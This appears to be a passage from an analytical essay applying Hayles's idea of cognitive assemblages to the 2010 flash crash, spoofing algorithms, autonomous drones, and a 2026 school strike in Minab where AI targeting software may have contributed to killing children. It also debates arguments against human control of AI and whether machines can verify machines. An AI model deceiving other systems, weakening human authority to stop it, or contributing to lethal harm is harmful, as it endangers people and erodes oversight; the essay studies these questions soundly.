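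She also cites the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, who analyzed more than 18,500 extreme price movements from 2006 to 2011. They argued that markets had shifted abruptly from a phase in which people and machines traded together to one in which only machines traded. In their model, extreme events become more likely as algorithms have less time to act and their strategies become more alike. Hayles notes that the model assumes algorithms have few strategies to choose from when time is short.

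This supports only the claim that a crash became more likely. The scale also differs, since Johnson's events were ultrafast, whereas the crash of 6 May lasted minutes, involved many markets and left time for frightened people to switch off their machines. Hayles has good grounds for saying that automated responses amplified the fall, but her evidence doesn't show that the regulators blamed the wrong cause or that a crash was inevitable.

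### How algorithms deceive one another

Johnson's model treats the algorithms in the aggregate, whereas MacKenzie wanted to know how they affect each other. He conducted 185 interviews, mainly in Chicago and New York, with high-frequency traders, developers, exchange staff, regulators and others. He also attended industry meetings and visited a data center. His article opens by quoting a sentence from Hayles about data flows between machines, but he takes his main idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied how people behave in one another's presence.

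MacKenzie found that trading algorithms mostly don't communicate directly but interact through an exchange's order book, an electronic file that lists the current bids to buy and offers to sell. In his illustration, an order book contains bids for 1,324 shares and offers of 4,240. Since more shares are for sale than buyers want, an algorithm might predict a fall in price and sell. Real algorithms refine this calculation, for example by giving full weight to offers at the best price, half weight to those a cent away and a quarter to those two cents away.

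This means that an algorithm, or the person using it, can gain by misleading other algorithms. In what traders call "spoofing," someone places large orders that they mean to cancel, so that other algorithms predict a price change and act on it. To guard against this, one of MacKenzie's interviewees had programmed his firm's algorithms to give a single large order less weight than several small ones of the same total size, because the large order was less likely to be real. Another became suspicious of orders that kept growing. On the exchange in question, increasing an order sends it to the back of the queue, which makes sense only if the trader doesn't want it filled.

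In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a west London trader, with spoofing and alleged that his orders had contributed to the flash crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. An account of the crash based only on Waddell & Reed's order and the high-frequency traders' response omits Sarao's orders, and Hayles's chapter does not discuss them.

MacKenzie also suggests caution about the idea that interacting algorithms behave like a swarm, which *Unthought* takes from the sociologist Ann-Christina Lange. In a swarm, order emerges as each member responds to its neighbors, but trading algorithms respond to an order book that shows nearly the whole market for a given share, a point MacKenzie credits to Yuval Millo. The difference matters in practice because a false entry in a shared record can simultaneously mislead every algorithm that reads it.

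### Fast, simple and supervised

In his interviews, MacKenzie found that the fastest algorithms were surprisingly simple. A program that offers to buy at $44.99 and to sell at $45.00 earns a cent per share if both orders go through, but only if it gets near the front of the queue. It has no time for elaborate reasoning, so it uses rough counts of bids and offers. Algorithms that can run slightly slower make more sophisticated inferences. At the time of the interviews, machine learning played a limited role in predicting prices, partly because the patterns were so faint. These findings lend some support to Johnson's assumption that speed narrows the choice of strategies.

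Beverungen and Lange (2018), in *Cognition in High-frequency Trading*, draw a different conclusion from the same simplicity. They argue that the algorithms have to be "stupid", and that this stupidity, together with competition, limits how far financial markets can be automated. They also dispute media theorists who treat high-frequency trading as the prime example of technology that exploits the half-second before awareness to control people through their feelings. Drawing on Hayles's idea that consciousness has drawbacks, above all its slowness, they suggest that traders actively develop modes of awareness that take these drawbacks into account.

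If they are right, people remain part of the assemblage despite the temporal gap, but their work moves to before and after the trades, and to watching for situations that a fast, simple program will misread. This is a better use of Hayles's concept than the all-machine market she takes from Johnson.

People also change what the algorithms do by changing the law. In *Unthought*, Hayles is doubtful about regulation because finance is too entangled with its algorithms, and she had earlier argued that every new rule creates new ways to game the system. A reviewer in Electronic Book Review found this "unnecessarily pessimistic" and pointed out that Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders had both proposed taxes on high-frequency trading in 2016. MacKenzie gives a more telling example, from a trader who told him that the spoofing detected by the firm's algorithms fell sharply in the three weeks after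 the first criminal indictment in October 2014. The same trader said that spoofing was being replaced by a new kind of order, which traders still meant to cancel but used to find out which other orders were real. One trader's impression over three weeks is limited evidence, but it supports both sides, since the rule reduced spoofing and traders began to work around it.

### What feedback leaves out

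Much of this could be described as feedback between algorithms. The Amazon price rose because a multiplier was greater than one, and Waddell & Reed's sales grew because they were tied to trading volume, which they helped to increase. Hayles's concept adds nothing to that arithmetic, and it would not have helped anyone predict when a crash would come.

The concept is more useful for explaining what went wrong. A firm that posted a stub quote of one cent meant that it did not want to trade, but the exchange's computer matched the quote as it would any other bid. Feedback explains how the market fell to that quote, but to explain why the resulting trade was a mistake, one has to recognize that the firm and the computer interpreted the quote differently.

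Spoofing is a still better example, because it meets the biosemioticians' condition that an interpretation can be wrong. Like the bird's feigned broken wing, a spoof order works by deception. It does its damage because other algorithms take it as a sign of coming sales that never arrive. This condition is easy to meet, since even a thermostat can be fooled with an ice cube. But trading algorithms, unlike a thermostat, also estimate which signals are likely to be false and discount them.

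This counts against a rival account that Christiaens prefers. The philosopher Maurizio Lazzarato describes traders and their software as a single assemblage, run by signals that act as commands and represent nothing. Christiaens values this account because it includes a critique of finance, which he finds missing from sociologists' descriptions of markets as networks of human and nonhuman actors. But Lazzarato's account leaves out that an order in the order book can be misleading about what will happen next. Hayles can easily describe this in terms of interpretation.

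MacKenzie also explained it, using Goffman's vocabulary and far more evidence, but Hayles's concept has a broader scope. He studies how algorithms affect one another and treats law, regulation and the power of banks as outside influences. A cognitive assemblage includes the people who make decisions in these areas. On 6 May 2010, the participants included whoever chose the rule that tied sales to 9 percent of trading volume, the firms that posted prices at which they didn't intend to trade, the traders who shut down their systems and the designers of the five-second trading halt.

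## Who is responsible when people and machines decide together?

Many people and programs took part in the flash crash, but identifying them doesn't establish who is to blame. In *Ethics for cognitive assemblages*, Hayles (2022) finds "alarmingly few" ethical frameworks that could help. Most ethical theories concern individual human beings and leave out the machines that now share in decisions.

### Judging the whole assemblage

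In a passage of *Unthought* that Amoore quotes, Hayles proposes shifting attention from the individual, as the seat of free will and responsibility, to "the consequences of the actions the assemblage as a whole performs". The Amazon pricing loop shows why this makes sense, since someone who checked only one seller's rule would have found little wrong with it.

The next step is to look for inflection points, places in an assemblage where an intervention can change what the whole system does. Hayles insists that ethics "cannot be plastered on as an afterthought" and has to be part of how the system operates. She does not use the five-second trading halt in Chicago as an example, but it fits this description well, because a code of conduct for traders could not have worked in five seconds.

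Finding such points takes detailed knowledge of how people and machines work together at a particular site. Hayles doesn't expect this knowledge to yield complete control. She thinks mid-twentieth-century cyberneticians were right about the growing importance of communication between people and machines, but wrong to think that feedback mechanisms were the key to controlling the future.

Judging an assemblage by its consequences also requires a view of which consequences are good, and Hayles says less about this. She said on the podcast The Good Robot that the challenge is to bring artificial cognizers into social and economic life without losing human values, which she thinks should be paramount. She also grants that the verdict depends on how one frames the case. In her interview with Damiani, she discussed researchers who put digital sensors in forests. She says that picturing the forest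 as part of a digital system leads to very different ethical imperatives than picturing the sensors as part of the forest.

The same is true of markets. If the assemblage is only the exchange, the main question about the flash crash of 6 May 2010 is whether prices recovered, but if it includes people with savings in shares, it also matters who sold at the bottom. Someone has to decide what the assemblage includes before judging what it does, and a firm under investigation will usually prefer a narrow definition.

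### Ethical agents that are not responsible

In her 2019 essay on computers and meaning, Hayles writes that computational media "act as ethical agents", but that the humans who design, implement and maintain them remain responsible. Her example, taken from Amoore, is machine-learning software that helps intelligence analysts find connections across emails, social media posts and other data. It runs on a platform that Amazon Web Services supplies under a $600 million contract. One analyst said the software "allows us to say correlation is enough". Hayles adds that correlation can be enough to detain someone on suspicion of terrorism.

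This software helps analysts find people they already suspect, and it also changes whom they can come to suspect. Hayles draws here on Latour and the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argue that technical systems are not neutral tools because they alter what people can know.

Her two claims conflict only if an agent must also be answerable for what it does. A dog that bites a postman has interpreted a situation and made a choice, in Hayles's sense, but its owner pays the damages. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, whose 2004 article is cited in *Ethics for Cognitive Assemblages*, similarly argued that an artificial agent can be a source of moral good or harm without being responsible for it.

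The claims are therefore consistent, but Hayles still needs a reason to place responsibility with people. She told Damiani that it isn't clear whether free will operates in an assemblage that includes AI. She told Zournazi that recognizing algorithms as decision-makers has important consequences for the view that only humans can act ethically. If programmers' choices are no freer than their programs', freedom can't be what makes the programmers responsible.

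A better reason for holding people responsible appears in MacKenzie's study of trading. Amoore quotes its remark that "humans, not algorithms" face prosecution for spoofing. People can fear a penalty, explain what they did and change the system afterwards, none of which requires a strong form of free will. This reason also lets Hayles keep her asymmetry between people and machines without claiming that only people decide anything.

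Hayles's list of responsible people is too short. It covers those who design, implement and maintain a system but not those who use it or order its use, such as an analyst who has someone detained because of a correlation. The omission matters most in war, where the person who gives the order may have had no part in building the system.

### Drones and drone swarms

In *Nonconscious Cognitions*, Hayles asks who should be held responsible when a drone or robot acting autonomously kills someone, and mentions the device, the people who set it in motion and the manufacturer as candidates. Her later discussion of drones in *Unthought* suggests that one has to know how the assemblage distributes decisions before choosing among these candidates.

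The operators of a remotely piloted drone watch the video, decide what they are looking at and fire, while software helps keep the aircraft stable and on course. An autonomous drone would identify and attack a target using criteria that people had set earlier. In a swarm, each drone would also respond to its neighbors, so the attack as a whole could develop in a way that nobody had programmed into any single drone.

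Hayles holds that autonomous drones and swarms involve "different distributions of choices, interpretations, and decisions", but still belong to assemblages of human and technical cognizers. People make their decisions earlier, when they write the target criteria, test the recognition software, choose the area and order the launch, so the word "autonomous" is misleading if it suggests that no people are involved. Hayles calls the distribution of ethical responsibility for whether an action is taken "asymmetric", which fits her later view that machines share in decisions while people are accountable for them.

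The inflection points also change with the weapon. A remote pilot can hold fire until the last moment, so a rule that a person must approve each shot could prevent a mistake. The same rule would be close to a formality if one person had to approve 50 attacks by a swarm within a few seconds. Then the last useful chance to intervene might come before launch, or when officials decide whether to buy the swarm.

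Hayles does not treat such purchases as inevitable. She wants societies to "collectively decide" how much autonomy to give technical systems, and warns that in designing them "we are partially designing ourselves". Hayward, who attended one of her lectures, took from her examples that drone swarms need scrutiny, even though related technologies have greatly improved people's lives. Neither Hayles's warning nor her call for a collective decision sets a limit on autonomy, and both people who want to ban autonomous weapons and people who want to build them carefully could accept her whole analysis.

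### The case against human control

Amoore disputes the usual demand that humans stay in control. She does so in her introduction to a 2019 special issue of *Theory, Culture & Society* on Hayles's work, which grew out of a 2015 workshop with Hayles at Durham University. She starts from *How We Became Posthuman*, where Hayles contrasts the "ethical imperative that humans keep control" with the view that conscious agency "has never been in control".

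Amoore adds that no programmer wrote the rule that a trained machine-learning model applies, so one can't explain what the model does by going back to its source code. Yet Amoore observes in *On Intuition* that people in legal cases keep looking for an identifiable human to hold accountable, such as a particular surgeon, even when humans and learning machines have acted together.

Amoore's argument is persuasive if "control" means mastery of everything a system does, which nobody has over a large trained model. But it can also mean the authority to set limits and stop the system, which doesn't require anyone to understand every step. The trading halt's designers could not have explained every order on 6 May, but their rule still stopped the fall. Amoore's argument doesn't count against this second kind of control, and Hayles's inflection points seem to depend on it.

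Three other articles in the issue examine what happens to the person who is supposed to be in control. In *Algorithmic personalisation as a mode of individuation*, Lury and Day study recommendation systems. Drawing on the anthropologist Nick Seaver, they describe a grid with users along one side, items along the other and ratings where they meet. Most cells are empty because most people have rated few items, and the algorithm predicts the missing ratings. If two customers like the same three jackets and one of them also likes a fourth, the system may recommend the fourth to the other. When that customer responds, a real rating replaces the prediction and changes other predictions too.

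The system needs no information about anyone's age or class. It addresses each customer as a unique "you", but it builds that "you" from other people's behavior, so Lury and Day say that one is "always more and less than one". The clothing service Stitch Fix, which combines algorithms with human judgment, goes further by sending customers clothes without a preview, so that their prejudices won't stop them from choosing things they would like.

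Lury and Day mention Hayles only in passing, but their account bears on her ethics. Many thousands of people, some unknowingly, help select a jacket by rating other jackets, and it would be absurd to hold them responsible for the result. Contributing to an assemblage's decision is therefore not enough to make someone responsible for it.

Michael Dieter and David Gauthier study the timing of interfaces. As Amoore reports, they show how designers keep "technical delays and waiting times within tolerable limits", and how this complicates the idea of a fully informed user who deliberates before acting. A person who taps "agree" on a screen built to limit delays still makes a choice, but the designers have influenced how much thought goes into it. Those delays are potential inflection points, since an extra second before an irreversible step might change what people do.

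Matzner (2019), in *The Human is Dead, Long Live the Algorithm!*, is more suspicious of the idea that algorithms displace people. Using examples from surveillance and architecture, he argues that handing decisions to algorithms maintains the power of the "liberal, autonomous" subject, the self-governing individual whom Hayles had criticized, even though it seems to move the human out of the center. A border guard, for instance, may say that the computer selected a traveler for questioning. The guard appears to have given up a decision but can still detain the traveler.

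In the interview that concludes the issue, Hayles says she does not consider herself an "ethicist". Amoore disagrees and finds a profound sense of ethics in her work. Both have a point, because Hayles says a good deal about where to look for harm and where to intervene but does not offer a theory of blame.

### Can firms and officials hide behind the assemblage?

That gap invites the objection that, if agency is spread across a network, a company or a ministry can blame the network. Political theorists know a version of this as the "problem of many hands", Dennis Thompson's 1980 name for the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many officials contribute to a decision. In the special issue, Matzner comes closest to raising this objection, although he is more concerned with power than with blame. Amoore also asks whether a composite of people and machines can "be meaningfully called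 to account", but she does not accuse Hayles of excusing anyone.

Tracing an assemblage usually identifies more responsible people than the ordinary search for a culprit, which tends to stop at whoever touched the controls last. Boeing's 737 Max is a good example, and *Ethics for Cognitive Assemblages* cites several news reports about it. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The pilots were the last people at the controls, but according to the reports' headlines, Boeing relied on one sensor of a kind that people had flagged to the US aviation regulator 216 times, and it resisted pilots' calls for a fix.

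Hayles also maintains that people still act as individuals within their networks. She told Damiani that the communities of microbes inside people influence their decisions. But when Anna Karenina throws herself in front of a train, which is as bad for her microbes as for her, Hayles says that she makes the decision as an individual. The same reasoning could apply to an executive who approves a design after reading a warning about it.

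This reply meets only part of the objection. An investigator can use the concept to find everyone whose decision mattered, but needs other tests to compare their responsibility, such as who could have foreseen the harm and who had the authority to prevent it. An organization can still avoid those tests by talking about "the assemblage as a whole". To prevent this, the people who build ethics into a system would have to record, before anything goes wrong, who is answerable at each inflection point. Hayles's demand for an ethics intrinsic to the system supports keeping such a record, but doesn't by itself require it.

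### Can a machine check a machine?

In *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, Hua (2026) applies the concept to office work with generative AI, arguing that as AI takes over drafting documents, checking them becomes the main constraint. People know why each sentence is in a report they wrote, but when they check a model's report, they are auditing a different cognizer, with its own biases and ways of failing. Hua prefers Hayles's concept to the "extended mind" of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which treats external aids as continuous with a person's own thinking. This is a good application of Hayles's concept, which explains why checking fluent text can be hard even for someone who writes well.

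Hua then attributes a stronger claim to Hayles, that conscious evaluation "cannot be outsourced to a nonconscious cognizer". On this view, verification must remain a conscious human task however good machines become. Hua gives page numbers in *Unthought* for Hayles's definitions of cognition and the cognitive assemblage, but not for this claim.

Much of what Hayles has written counts against it. In the satellite-docking system she praised in 2019, one machine checks another, using what its designers call "a mechanism to verify the findings of the vision system". She also doesn't regard consciousness as especially reliable for checking. She told Zournazi that it "fabulates" when something bizarre happens, editing out or changing whatever doesn't fit a conventional picture. This is a serious weakness in someone whose job is to notice anomalies.

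Hayles's view that humans remain responsible comes closest to supporting Hua, but it concerns who answers for a result, not who can check it. A hospital could let one program test another's output and still be liable for the treatment. Hua's claim is better read as an extension of Hayles's position than as a report of it.

If verification is conscious by definition, adding a human reviewer always seems like the solution. On Hayles's account, one would have to find out whether the reviewer improves what the assemblage does. Hua cites a more useful finding by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that people rely less on bad AI advice when the interface makes them form their own judgment first. This step is an inflection point in Hayles's sense, and it works because it changes when the person sees the machine's answer.

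### The school in Minab

The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raises many of these questions. It serves here as an illustration, and Hayles has not applied the concept to it herself. In "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026), *Newsweek* put the number of children killed at about 120. It also reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

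Several decisions could have contributed to the strike, and the concept of cognitive assemblages helps to distinguish them. Intelligence staff had to classify the building and keep its record up to date. The software may have proposed the target, ranked it or only displayed it. Anyone who received a warning had to decide whether to pass it on, and an officer had to approve the strike. Much earlier, officials had chosen to use the system, and its designers had decided how clearly it would show the age of its information.

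Commanders also chose the pace. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though reviewers can spend longer on each target by working in parallel and preparing targets in advance. A commander who sets such a pace is still deciding how much checking the staff can do.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to *The Next Web* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. Even if the first statement is true, it covers only the last decision. An officer who approves a target relies on earlier interpretations and may be unable to tell that one of them is years out of date.

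The concept can't establish what went wrong. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, published by *Outlook India* in September. If the software accurately displayed an old record, the people who kept the record and those who failed to check it are most responsible. If it recommended the school for reasons that no reviewer could inspect, its designers and the officials who put it into use bear more of the responsibility. If somebody read a clear warning and went ahead, the age of the record matters much less. Choosing between these accounts requires documents and testimony, and deciding whether anyone committed a crime also requires applying the law of war.
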